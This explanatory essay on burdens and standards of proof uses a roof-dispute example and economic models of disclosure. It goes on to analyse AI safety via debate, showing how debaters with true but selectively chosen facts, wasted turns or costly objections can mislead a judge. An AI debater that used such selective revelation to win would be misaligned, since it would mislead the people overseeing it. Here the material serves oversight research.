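Suppose a client must pay an inspector a flat fee, equal to the value of ten crates, before showing the judge any ruined crates. Small losses are then not worth proving. In equilibrium, clients who lost fewer than about 20 crates show nothing, and the judge awards each of them the value of about 10. A client who lost 20 could prove it, but would keep only 10 after paying the inspector, which is no better than staying silent. Unravelling therefore stops at about 20, even if the judge knows that every client still has the crates.

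An opponent will not necessarily bring out what a party leaves unsaid. Kartik and colleagues show that an opponent can make a party less willing to pay for proof, because each side expects the other's evidence to help its own case. Their theorem says that when two people disagree, each expects new information, on average, to move the other's belief towards their own.

For example, suppose the contractor has evidence from which it estimates an 80% chance that there was an agreement. The judge has not seen this evidence and puts the chance at 50%. The client's conduct, including what the client fails to show, will give the judge another clue, which points to the truth 80% of the time. If the clue points to an agreement, the judge's belief rises to 80%, and otherwise it falls to 20%. The contractor thinks there is a 68% chance that the clue will point to an agreement, so it expects the judge's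 belief to average about 61%. The contractor therefore gets part of the benefit of its evidence without paying to show it, and may decide not to spend the money.

The client reasons in the same way, so each party may show less than it would alone. Kartik and colleagues find that this can leave the judge worse off than with a single party, even when the two parties have opposite interests. Making evidence easier to show does not reliably solve the problem, because it helps a judge who hears one party but can hurt one who hears two.

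The effect reverses when hiding evidence, rather than showing it, costs money. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that the US road safety regulator imposed on Honda in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A party that risks such a fine has more reason to disclose when someone else may reveal the truth anyway. In the model, adding a second party then makes each party disclose at least as much as before, and the judge always benefits. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each party discloses exactly what it would alone, and the judge still benefits from hearing both.

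Penalising concealment therefore looks safer than subsidising disclosure. In the model, though, each party's evidence is independent of the other's given the truth, and Kartik and colleagues report that some of their conclusions change when both parties hold exactly the same evidence. In the roof dispute, both parties have the signed contract, but only the contractor has the supplier's receipt.

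## Who bears the burden of proof, and how heavy it is

A judge can draw every sound inference from what the parties showed and what they withheld, and still not know whether the client agreed to pay for the timber. She has to rule for one of them, so her verdict depends on how sceptical she is of the contractor's claim. Being sceptical can mean several things. She may think from the start that the claim is probably false, she may want to be very sure before granting it, or she may treat the parties alike except that the contractor loses if the evidence is exactly even.

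### Three sceptical judges

Suppose three judges hear the roof dispute. The doubtful judge starts out 15% confident in the claim and grants it if it ends up more likely true than false. The demanding judge starts at 50% but grants a claim only at 75% or more. The even-handed judge starts at 50% and grants any claim above 50%, so the contractor loses if the judge ends at exactly 50%.

The contractor may have any of three records: the phone log, a vague text message from the client, and an entry in the supplier's order book. Each is twice as likely to exist if the client agreed than if the client did not, independently of the others, so each one that exists doubles the odds that the claim is true.

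| Contractor's evidence | Doubtful judge | Demanding judge | Even-handed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15%, client wins | 50%, client wins | 50%, client wins |
| Log | 26%, client wins | 67%, client wins | 67%, contractor wins |
| Log and text | 41%, client wins | 80%, contractor wins | 80%, contractor wins |
| Log, text and order book | 59%, contractor wins | 89%, contractor wins | 89%, contractor wins |

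If the doubtful judge had started at 30%, she would have agreed with the demanding judge in every row, but for a different reason. A low prior is a belief about how often such claims are true, and records of past disputes could show that it is wrong. Those records can't settle how high the standard of proof should be, because that depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. A judge who confuses the two may count the same doubt twice. Suppose she starts at 15% because contractors often invent agreements, then demands 75% for the same reason. She will need evidence that is 17 times as likely if there was an agreement as if there wasn't, whereas with the same prior and a 50% standard she would need a ratio of only about six.

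The tie rule rarely decides the outcome, because a judge's belief is seldom exactly 50%. It matters mostly when she starts at 50% and nobody shows her anything useful. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) separates tie-breaking from the persuasion burden, which is how strong the evidence must be, and from the production burden, which is how much evidence a party must present to avoid losing by default.

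Criminal courts combine several of these protections. As *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) explains, Article 66 of the International Criminal Court's statute presumes the accused innocent, puts the burden on the prosecutor, and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Even if most people who reach trial are guilty, the judges may not hold that against the accused, so the presumption of innocence is not a statistical prior.

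### Deriving the standard from the costs of error

Let p be the judge's probability that the claim is true, c₁ the cost of wrongly granting it, and c₂ the cost of wrongly refusing it. Granting the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c₁. Refusing it has an expected cost of pc₂. Granting is at least as good when (1 − p)c₁ ≤ pc₂, which rearranges to

p ≥ c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

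If p equals the threshold exactly, the two expected costs are the same, so a rule that the proponent loses ties does no harm.

In the roof dispute, either mistake leaves the wrong person $1,300 short. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. Courts and commentators usually defend the ordinary civil standard this way, although Kaplow finds their explanations brief and suspects that 50% appeals largely because it is an obvious number. If wrongly granting the claim is twice as bad as wrongly denying it, the threshold is 2/3, or 0.67. If it is ten times as bad, as it might be when a finding of fraud would close the contractor's business, the threshold is 10/11, or 0.91.

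High stakes alone don't justify a high standard of proof. Kaplow points out that multiplying the harm from both kinds of mistake by the same factor doesn't change the balance between them. A $1.3 million bill therefore calls for the same threshold as a $1,300 one, unless the larger sum makes one kind of mistake worse relative to the other.

Raising the threshold for granting a claim means fewer claims are wrongly granted but more are wrongly refused. Suppose a judge hears the evidence in 100 disputes and puts the chance that there was an agreement at 10%, 30%, 60%, 80% and 95% in five groups of 20. Her beliefs are accurate, so 12 of the 20 claims she rates at 60% are true. In the last three columns, a wrongly refused claim counts as 1 unit of harm, and a wrongly granted one counts as 1, 2 or 10.

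| Threshold | False claims granted | True claims refused | Total cost, ratio 1 | Total cost, ratio 2 | Total cost, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13 | 8 | 21 | 34 | 138 |
| 0.67 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 46 |

Each threshold does the least total harm when the two kinds of error are weighted by the ratio it was derived from. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.91 spares 12 clients from paying bills they don't owe but leaves 28 more contractors unpaid for work the client agreed to. Whether the parties should accept such a lopsided split of errors is a question of fairness.

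The formula works only if the judge's probabilities are well calibrated. If an overconfident judge rates claims at 95% when only 80% of them are true, those claims will pass a threshold of 0.91 even though one in five is false. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) warns that a judge has to recognise that the evidence is insufficient before applying the burden of proof, and that an AI judge that decides on the merits anyway would undermine procedural justice.

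### When neither side has proof

The burden can also arise from how often each side can prove its case. Among the contractors who claimed a spoken agreement, half were telling the truth and 80% of those could prove it, which left 10 true claims without proof in every 100 disputes. Suppose clients can disprove 40% of the 50 false claims, which leaves 30 they can't disprove. Both sides are then silent in 40 disputes, only 10 of which involve a true claim. When both are silent, the judge's belief that the claim is true therefore falls from 0.5 to 10/40, or 0.25.

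The contractor's silence alone would have lowered the belief to 0.17. The client's silence brings it only partway back up, because the client was less likely to have proof. If only the client's phone had recorded the call, their chances of having proof might be reversed, and the belief after both stayed silent would rise to 0.75. If their chances were equal, it would stay at 0.5.

Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studies an arbitrator who sets compensation and cannot verify how much each party knows. After an inconclusive hearing, the arbitrator should lean against the party more likely to have had evidence, so the better-informed party carries the heavier burden. In the example, a judge who finds for the client when both parties are silent is wrong in 10 disputes out of 100, compared with 30 for a judge who finds for the contractor.

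This explains how two advocates can outperform an investigating judge. An investigator whose chance of finding proof is the average of the parties' chances, 60%, learns the truth in 60 of 100 disputes, guesses in the other 40, and gets 20 wrong. The judge who hears the parties gets only 10 wrong, because she can still draw an inference from their silence when neither offers proof. Shin traces the advantage to increasing returns to a party's information. If the contractor's chance of having proof rises from 80% to 90%, the judge's errors fall from 10 to 5. If the client's rises from 40% to 50%, her errors stay at 10, since she was already finding for the client when neither offered proof. She therefore makes fewer errors with one well-informed party and one poorly informed party than with two average ones. In this simplified version, the advantage disappears when both parties are equally likely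 to have proof.

The comparison also gives Shin's two advocates two independent looks at the evidence and the investigator only one, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note. An investigator with two independent looks, each with a 60% chance of success, would learn the truth in 84 of 100 disputes and be wrong in 8, which is slightly better than the judge with two advocates.

Other models are less favourable to advocates. Vaccari finds that when parties can misreport the facts at a cost, there are always some conditions under which the judge would learn more by investigating. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, say that their findings on the cost of disclosing evidence qualify Shin's case for adversarial procedure. In Kobayashi and Froeb's *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (2000), the judge works from the difference between the two parties'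 most favourable evidence, while the investigator averages a neutral sample. The parties know more but the investigator is unbiased, and neither procedure is always better.

When one side holds the records, a judge may be able to get them instead of inferring what they contain. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), US courts can order a party to hand over evidence before trial, decide who pays for the search, punish the destruction of records, and let the factfinder assume that missing records would have hurt the party responsible for them. Ordering a party to produce the client's recording is better than guessing at its contents, if the recording exists and the search doesn't cost more than the dispute is worth.

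### Who goes looking

So far we have assumed that each party has a fixed chance of having proof, but someone has to search for it. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider agents whose effort nobody can observe and whose pay can depend only on the final decision. They find that two advocates with opposed interests do better than a single unbiased agent, because they either find more information or cost less to motivate.

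Suppose the judge will split the $1,300 unless the evidence favours one side, and pays an investigator a bonus for evidence that breaks the tie. An investigator who finds something for the contractor has earned the bonus. Finding equally strong evidence for the client would lead the judge to split the bill and would lose the investigator the bonus, so the investigator stops looking. A bigger bonus only makes stopping more attractive, and a bonus for split bills would reward an investigator who never looked for evidence. An advocate for the client has no such conflict, because evidence for the client always helps.

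Advocates also withhold evidence that hurts their case. Kim (2015), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony*, weighs this against their greater willingness to pay for experts. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time, the judge initially thinks each side is equally likely to be right, and the contractor loses without an expert's support. Hiring the expert raises the court's chance of a correct verdict from 50% to 80% and the contractor's chance of winning from zero to 50%. If a correct verdict is worth as much to the court as winning is to the contractor, the contractor would pay a higher fee than the court would. But Kim finds that, for the same amount of advice, the court decides more accurately when it appoints the experts itself.

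The burden of proof also affects how much the parties spend in total. Hay and Spier argue that courts can use it to hold down the cost of a dispute, since requiring one party to produce evidence partly relieves the other of doing so. Suppose 25 of 100 contractors' claims are true, and whichever party is right can always prove it for $100. Every verdict is then correct, whoever has the burden. If the contractors have it, 25 of them spend a total of $2,500, and the other 75 claims fail for lack of proof. If the clients have it, 75 of them spend a total of $7,500.

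When proof is expensive, a judge may do better by refusing to hear one side. Emons and Fluet (2016), in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, study two informed parties who must each pay to report the truth. In the ruined-crates dispute, suppose most clients lost about 50 crates. If nobody reports, the judge will award about 50, so neither party pays to report when the true loss is close to that, as it usually is. If she bars the contractor from reporting, she will treat the client's silence as a sign of a small loss. Clients with ordinary losses then pay to prove them, and only the rare small losses go unreported. Emons and Fluet note that barring a party has no such benefit when reporting is free.

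### Effects on conduct

The threshold formula minimizes the expected loss from the verdict in a dispute that has already arisen. But verdicts also affect how carefully the next contractor builds a roof. In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) look for the rule that gives people the strongest reason to take care when evidence of care is imperfect.

Suppose photographs show loose boards after 60% of careless jobs and, because of storms, after 20% of careful ones. If a roofer with loose boards must pay $5,000, carelessness raises the roofer's expected bill by $2,000 (40% of $5,000). Any roofer who would save less than that by being careless will take care. Demougin and Fluet show that the best deterrent is to hold the defendant liable whenever the evidence is more likely after carelessness than after care. They equate this rule with the ordinary civil standard,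 combined with rules that exclude evidence of how often such defendants are careless.

Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, objects that the ordinary standard instead depends on how likely it is that this defendant was careless, taking into account how common carelessness is. In a hypothetical group of 100 roofers, 18 of the 90 careful ones and 6 of the 10 careless ones have loose boards. A roofer with loose boards is then only 25% likely to have been careless and should win under the ordinary standard. But if loose boards never lead to liability, roofers have no reason to take care, so a rule that gives more accurate verdicts while carelessness is rare would encourage more of it.

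Demougin and Fluet find that courts and parties can settle into a bad equilibrium even with the right standard of proof. For example, a patient may have limited evidence that a doctor was negligent, and only the doctor may have more. If the court treats the doctor's silence as suspicious, innocent doctors produce their records, so silence does suggest negligence. If the court expects nothing from the doctor, the doctor has no reason to pay for producing records, silence means little, and patients with limited evidence don't sue. Both patterns sustain themselves, but an instruction that the doctor bears the burden of proof can move everyone to the first, which is better. A judge can do the same without a general rule by announcing during the hearing how she will rule if nobody adds evidence.

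Kaplow's larger objection is that fear of a wrong verdict also discourages good conduct, an effect he calls chilling. Suppose judges wrongly find against 30% of contractors who make necessary emergency repairs. Only 100 contractors dare to make them, and 30 pay damages they don't owe. If a stricter standard of proof cuts the risk to 20%, and 200 contractors are then willing to make the repairs, 40 pay wrongly. Counting only wrongful verdicts would make the stricter standard look worse than it is, because it leaves out the 100 additional useful repairs.

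Kaplow therefore rejects treating c₁ and c₂ as constants. The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how many people change their behaviour because of it, and that depends on the standard. He would set the standard by comparing the harmful acts it deters with the useful ones it discourages, which could put it well above or below 50%. He admits the numbers would be hard to get. The formula works better when the decision concerns only the future, as with a licence or a new medicine. If withholding a treatment from someone who needs it is ten times as bad as giving it to someone who doesn't, the threshold is 1/11, and a 20% chance that the patient needs it is enough to justify giving it.

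### Which side is the proponent

"The client agreed to pay $1,300" and "The client never agreed to pay more than $20,000" are both claims, but the contractor is the proponent in the roof dispute because the client still has the money. If the client had paid the full $21,300 and later asked for $1,300 back, the client would have been the proponent. An even-handed judge might then have left the money with the contractor if the only evidence was a phone log.

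Arbitrators have faced this problem. In 1930 Britain and France went to arbitration over the British arrest of a Frenchman, Chevreau, in Persia. O'Malley (2012) recounts in *Rules of Evidence in International Arbitration* that, under their agreement, both governments were expected to produce evidence for their own allegations, and that the French agent took this to mean there was no claimant and no respondent. The widely used UNCITRAL arbitration rules, which O'Malley quotes, likewise require each party to prove the facts it relies on for "its claim or defence". This requirement helps when the client raises a separate defence, such as having already paid, but it helps less when the parties simply contradict each other about one phone call.

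The threshold formula avoids the problem because it weighs how bad each wrong outcome is, regardless of which side is the proponent. If wrongly making the client pay is ten times as bad as wrongly leaving the contractor unpaid, the judge needs a probability of 0.91 that there was an agreement. If the claim is instead "there was no agreement", the two errors switch places in the formula, so the new proponent needs a probability of only 0.09. The verdict is the same under either wording, except perhaps when the probability is exactly at the threshold.

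A fixed standard for whichever party is the proponent works differently. If the proponent must meet a 75% standard in the 100 disputes from the error table, the contractor, as proponent, wins the 40 in which the judge puts the chance of an agreement at 80% or 95%. If the client is the proponent, the client wins only the 20 disputes in which the judge puts that chance at 10%, and the contractor wins the other 80. The winner of 40 disputes therefore depends only on which party is labeled the proponent.

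If the law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, it favours whoever holds the money. Contractors then have a reason to demand payment in advance, and clients have a reason to withhold it. In public decisions, the same rule protects whatever is already in place. Suppose a town is considering a requirement that clients approve extra work in writing, and the evidence gives a 60% chance that the requirement does more good than harm. If any change must meet a 75% standard, the town won't adopt the requirement. But if the town already had it, the same evidence would not be enough to repeal it, because the chance that repeal is the better choice is only 40%.

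Change can be expensive, and people may have made plans around the existing rule. These may be good reasons to favour the status quo, and a designer can include them in c₁ as losses from wrongly granting the proposal. Adding a general presumption against change as well would count them twice.

Philosophers argue about similar defaults. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* quotes Lycan's view that anyone who calls something impossible, when it is not obviously so, owes an argument. It also mentions the presumption of innocence, atheism and the claim that a building site is safe to visit. The building site is the easiest to explain by comparing the consequences of each error, because wrongly believing the site is safe could get someone hurt, while wrongly believing it is dangerous only means missing a visit. The consequences of being wrong about impossibility are harder to identify,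 so the formula is less useful there.

Burdens can also attach to a single piece of evidence. Suppose a checker has passed a photograph as genuine, but the opponent says it is an AI-made fake. Proving this could be impossible, but if a bare accusation were enough to exclude the photograph, every record would be easy to attack. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* proposes that the party challenging an item must give concrete reasons but need not prove it false. If the reasons are too weak, the judge still decides how much weight the item deserves, and the prosecution still has to prove its case. The same threshold applies when the prosecution challenges the defence's evidence.

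*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) discusses Gaskins's complaint that public debate increasingly relies on the argument "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". Sometimes the other side's lack of proof is evidence against it. But if a contractor loses to a client for lack of proof that an honest contractor wouldn't have had either, the client won only because the contractor had the burden of proof. If the judge reports her probability that a claim is true along with the verdict, readers can tell whether she thinks a losing claim is false or fell just short of the required proof.

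## When true but selected facts mislead the judge

A judge who applies the right burden of proof can still find for the wrong side if the parties only have time to show her some of the facts. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out when this happens in feature debate, a simplified game in which two parties can only take turns revealing true facts.

### How feature debate works

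In this game the world is a list of features, w₁, w₂, w₃, …, each a number between 0 and 1. A feature might record whether the client sent a certain text message, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The answer to the question is the value of some function f of the features, also between 0 and 1. In the roof dispute, f could be 1 if the client agreed to pay and 0 otherwise. Both parties can see the whole list, but the judge knows only how likely each possible list is.

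Each party first commits to an answer without seeing the other's. A coin toss decides who speaks first, and the parties then alternate until each has revealed N features. Neither may repeat a feature that has already been revealed, but either can effectively pass by revealing an irrelevant one. The judge's final belief, b, is the average value of f across all the lists that fit what she has seen. If the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first party's payoff is |b − a₂| − |b − a₁| and the second party's is the negative of that, so the answer closer to b wins.

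Kovařík and Carey leave lying out of the analysis because an opponent could point out a lie, and the judge could then test it and penalise the liar. Their judge updates correctly on each fact but treats the facts as if nobody had selected them, so she never makes a sceptical inference from what a party left out. Experiments give this assumption some support. Jin and colleagues found that many people are not sceptical enough when information is withheld. *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015) reports a similar result from an experiment in which anyone who understood that the information was selected could easily allow for it, but "essentially no subject" did so optimally.

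A debate is truth-promoting if the true answer wins in every equilibrium in every possible world. It is ε-truth-promoting if the winning answer is never more than ε from the truth. A looser definition averages the error over all possible worlds.

### Enough turns, and one too few

If the answer depends on at most N features, a debate with N turns per party is truth-promoting. A party that gives the true answer can reveal every relevant feature in its own N turns, whatever the opponent does, and the judge's belief will then equal the truth. The truthful party therefore beats any opponent who gave a different answer.

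Neither party gives a false answer in equilibrium. The rules treat the parties alike, so each can expect a payoff of zero in equilibrium. If one party sometimes gave a false answer, the other could expect more than zero by always telling the truth, so the parties would not be in equilibrium.

The guarantee no longer holds when the answer depends on N + 1 features. For some questions, the error then reaches 1, the largest possible, in at least one world. For others, the error averages 1/2 over all worlds, and a judge could do as well by answering "one half" without hearing the debate.

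### A claim that needs five things to be true

Suppose the contractor may charge for the timber only if five conditions hold: the old boards were unsound, the repair could not wait, the contractor gave notice, the price was normal and the new timber met the building code. All five hold, but the judge doesn't know this. She gives each condition a 50% chance, independently of the others, so she starts with a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, that the contractor may charge.

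The contractor needs five turns to prove all five conditions, but each party has only three. The contractor proves three conditions, and the client reveals the colour of the shed and two other irrelevant facts. Two conditions remain unproven, so the judge's belief ends at 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25. If the contractor answered yes and the client answered no, the client wins without revealing any relevant facts.

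The error is larger when the conditions are rare. If each had a 1% chance of holding, and a contractor proved four of the five, the judge would still see only a 1% chance that all five hold. Kovařík and Carey give an example where the error is exactly 1. In it, features can take any value from 0 to 1, and the claim is true only if every relevant feature equals 1.

The judge's starting belief, though, is that all five conditions hold in only one dispute in 32, so a verdict for the client would be correct in the other 31. The failure becomes common only if that belief is wrong. If most contractors who sue have met all five conditions, for example, she will reject most of the valid claims she hears.

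A sceptical judge would do much better. The client could have won by revealing a single unmet condition, so a client who talks about the colour of the shed instead probably has none. A winner rule can include this inference, provided the client could have shown an unmet condition if there was one.

### A question that turns on the last fact

Scepticism helps the judge less when no single fact favours either side. Suppose the client first said no to new timber, and on each of the next five days either reversed the previous instruction or let it stand. The final instruction was yes if the number of reversals was odd, which makes this what mathematicians call a parity question.

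If the judge thinks a reversal was as likely as not on each day, she starts at 50% and stays there until she knows about all five days, because any missing day could flip the answer. With four turns each, the parties could cover all five days between them, but either can prevent this by revealing irrelevant facts. The best answer for both parties is then 1/2, and since the truth is either 0 or 1, the error is 1/2 in every world.

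Such a debate teaches the judge nothing, but at least she can see that it hasn't. The same question can also make her confident and wrong. Suppose she thinks the client had only a 5% chance of reversing the instruction on any given day, when in fact the client reversed it every day. As she learns of the reversals one at a time, her belief that the final instruction was yes moves as follows:

| Reversals revealed | Belief that the final instruction was yes |
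|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 100% |

After each reversal, the judge expects no others, so she sides with whoever the latest reversal favours. She would rarely see five reversals if her 5% estimate were right, but a judge who underestimates how often clients change their minds could see that many regularly.

### Who speaks last

In this example, the verdict depends on who speaks last. When each party has two turns and both play as well as possible, the judge ends at 14% if the client speaks last and at 83% if the contractor does. The last speaker can reveal one more reversal if the judge is leaning against them, or an irrelevant fact if she is leaning their way, and nobody can reply.

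Kovařík and Carey prove that speaking last never hurts in feature debate. They also show that the best answers are exactly those between the two final beliefs, here 14% and 83%. If the parties choose different answers in that range, the last speaker's payoff equals the difference between their answers.

A wide range is a warning sign for designers because the truth cannot be close to both ends, so at least one of the best answers must be wrong by half the width or more. In the example, the width is 69 percentage points, so the error is at least 34 points. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the speaking order changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting. A designer could check for this by running the same debate in both orders.

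A debate can pass this check and still end far from the truth. The debate over the five conditions ends at 25% whoever speaks last, although the truth is 100%. Tossing a coin for the last turn gives both parties the same chance of an advantage, but the verdict still depends on the toss.

With human judges, the advantage may go to the first speaker. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI-written debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The researchers told the debaters to stick to the facts of the story. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Kovařík and Carey had thought this possible because people may cling to the first account they hear.

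However, the experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order within each story never changed. Some of the 22-point gap may therefore come from differences between the stories. *When Order Matters* (2026) compares speaking orders in groups of AI models that answer in turn and settle on a majority answer. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them, it had more influence and the group was more accurate.

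### Objections that cost more to answer than to raise

A party can also win by using up the other side's turns. Say each party has three turns, and the contractor needs two to prove its claim, one for a text message approving the price and one for a record showing that the message came from the client's phone. The client reveals, truthfully, that someone had stolen the phone that week. The client had recovered it before the message went out, but proving this takes three more turns, for a police record, a phone company record and a dated photograph, so the contractor now needs five turns but has only three.

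Kovařík and Carey build such cases by pairing an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely fix. The judge gives the problem no weight until someone mentions it. Her belief in the claim then collapses, and it recovers only when the other party reveals the fix. If the client has d such objections and each takes k turns to answer, the client needs d turns to raise them and the contractor needs 2 + dk turns in total. With two objections like the stolen phone, the contractor would need eight turns.

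The correct side still wins if N is large enough to cover every fact that matters, including the objections and the answers to them. Before the debate begins, a designer may not know how large N must be.

### When the facts simply add up

The analysis is easier when each fact is independent evidence, meaning that if we already knew whether the claim was true, learning one fact would not make any other fact more or less likely. Kovařík and Carey suggest that the pros and cons of a car are often close to independent in this sense. Statements from two witnesses who repeat the same rumour are not independent.

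With independent facts, the judge can work in log-odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and log-odds are the logarithm of that number. Using base 2, even odds give 0, odds of 2 to 1 give 1, and odds of 4 to 1 give 2. The weight of a fact is

log₂ [P(fact if the claim is true) / P(fact if the claim is false)].

The judge adds the weight of each new fact to her current log-odds, so each party's best strategy is to reveal its strongest facts, whatever the other party does.

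Suppose the contractor's claim is correct and ten facts support it, each with a weight of 1. The client has three facts against it, each with a weight of 2. The judge starts at even odds, and the client reveals irrelevant facts after those three.

| Turns for each party | Log-odds | Judge's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | 33% |
| 3 | 3 − 6 = −3 | 11% |
| 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 | 50% |
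| 7 | 7 − 6 = +1 | 67% |
| 10 | 10 − 6 = +4 | 94% |

The judge reaches the wrong verdict after three turns and the right one after ten. It is further from the truth after three turns than after one, so adding turns doesn't always help. Speaking order makes no difference here, so the order check would not have caught the mistake.

Because both parties lead with their strongest facts, the judge can stop early in some debates. In a five-turn debate, the log-odds after three turns are −3. The contractor's latest fact weighed 1, so its last two facts can add at most 2, and the client is certain to win. The judge can save time by stopping then, but the verdict is still wrong.

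The judge can use the same reasoning to see how unsafe the verdict is. If she knows that only 13 facts matter, she can tell that seven are still missing after three turns. Each missing fact that favours the contractor weighs at most 1, so the full evidence could put the log-odds as high as +4, as it does in this case.

Debates can also stop early without much harm when everyone knows how much each fact could matter. Suppose a disputed bill lists items worth $640, $320, $160, $80 and so on, each half the one before, and the only question is which items the client approved. Either party can settle the first three items in three turns. The remaining items total at most $160, so the judge's estimate cannot be off by more than that. Kovařík and Carey prove a similar result for debates in which each turn reveals only part of a feature.

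### What changes when parties can make claims

Feature debate leaves out arguments about arguments. The parties can reveal facts, but they cannot make a broader claim and challenge the opponent to find a flaw in it. This omission is serious because such claims would solve the hard cases above. The contractor could assert that all five conditions hold, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-point example, and win unless the client disproved one. In the parity question, each party could state how many reversals took place in the first few days, and they could narrow their disagreement to a single day.

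The omission also limits which questions a debate can settle. Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, a judge who does only a manageable amount of work can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a manageable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical number of steps. A judge who relies only on revealed facts has to do all the reasoning herself, so she cannot settle questions nearly as hard. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the judge may need to look at very little when debaters can challenge individual steps.

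Kovařík and Carey accept much of this. They write that commitments and high-level claims "seem critical for the success of debate". They offer feature debate as a simple setting for studying some aspects of debate, and the hard cases as analogies for what can go wrong in realistic debates.

That defence seems reasonable. Allowing broader claims removes these examples, but other formats probably have hard cases too. Any judge can follow an argument only up to a certain length, and a true claim that needs a longer one will lose. It would help if a party could convince the judge that a question is too hard to explain in the time available, but then every party with a bad case would claim the same.

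### A naive jury that reaches the right answer

Selected facts don't always mislead a naive judge. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a jury that starts out biased and mistakes selected evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

A simplified version in Gong and McAfee's *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules* shows why. Suppose a client wants $6,400 back for a roof with faulty boards, and the judge will award a share of that sum equal to the share of boards that are faulty. Both parties know that 75% of the boards are faulty (P = 75%). Testing a randomly chosen board costs $100, or c = 1/64 of the amount at stake. The client shows the judge only faulty boards, and the contractor shows only sound ones.

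If the client shows x boards and the contractor shows y, the judge awards x/(x + y). To find one faulty board, the client has to test 1/P boards on average, at a cost of c/P. Finding a sound board costs the contractor c/(1 − P). Each party keeps going until one more board would cost as much as it gains:

y/(x + y)² = c/P for the client, and x/(x + y)² = c/(1 − P) for the contractor.

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x/y = P/(1 − P), so the award x/(x + y) is exactly P. With these numbers, each party tests 12 boards and finds nine faulty and three sound. The client shows only the faulty ones and the contractor only the sound ones. The judge therefore sees nine faulty boards and three sound ones, just as she would in an honest sample of 12, and awards 75%. The tests cost the parties $2,400 in total, so they would have done better to settle for $4,800 at the start.

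This works because the side the truth favors can find evidence with less effort and show more of it. A limit on turns removes that advantage. If each party could show only three boards, the judge would see three from each and award 50%.

Competition can also correct a judge's bias, though not always fully. Suppose she starts out as if she had already seen two sound boards. The contractor then chooses to show only one, and the award is still 9/12, or 75%. If she starts out as if she had seen five, the contractor shows none, the client shows ten or eleven, and the award drops to about 68%, so part of the bias survives.

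Other kinds of bias survive even when both sides produce evidence. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes a model from *Does jury bias matter?* (Farmer and Pecorino, 2000) in which the jury's bias multiplies the weight of the evidence instead of adding to it. If the judge counts every faulty board as half a board, the parties still show three faulty boards for every sound one, but the award is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Farmer and Pecorino also find that a strong bias lowers the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants contest, which evidence at trial cannot undo.

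Gong and McAfee find that making the loser pay the winner's costs pushes the award towards the side with the stronger case. In the extreme version, a client with 75% faulty boards would get the whole $6,400, and one with 40% would get nothing.

### When both sides explain the same evidence

Even if the judge sees every fact, the parties can disagree about what the facts mean. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) studies a trial in which everyone has the same evidence and each side offers a theory to explain it.

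Their numerical example can be applied to a dispute in which two surveyors estimate how much of the damage to a building a roofer caused. One estimates 20% and the other 50%. A theory consists of a value for the true share and a claim about how widely surveyors' estimates scatter around it. In the theory that best fits the two estimates, the share is 34.9%.

If the judge could always tell which theory fits better, both parties would propose the best-fitting theory, because a party that exaggerated would lose to a more moderate opponent. Suppose instead that she sometimes misjudges, picking each theory with a probability proportional to how well it fits. Exaggerating now has a benefit, because a party that exaggerates wins less often but gets more when it wins. In equilibrium, the client argues for 50.7% and the roofer for 25.3%. The client wins 43% of the time, so the award averages 36.2%.

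The average therefore leans towards the client, whose theory is more extreme and less likely than the roofer's. Both estimates lie in the lower half of the scale, so the client has more room to argue for a higher figure than the roofer has to argue for a lower one. The client also argues that surveyors' estimates vary widely, which makes the low one easier to explain away.

The lean amounts to only about $130 on damage of $10,000. Individual verdicts are much further off, because the judge awards either $5,070 or $2,530 when the best reading supports $3,490. Weighting the two awards by how well each theory fits would remove those swings but not the lean. The lean shrinks as the judge gets better at comparing theories or as the evidence grows.

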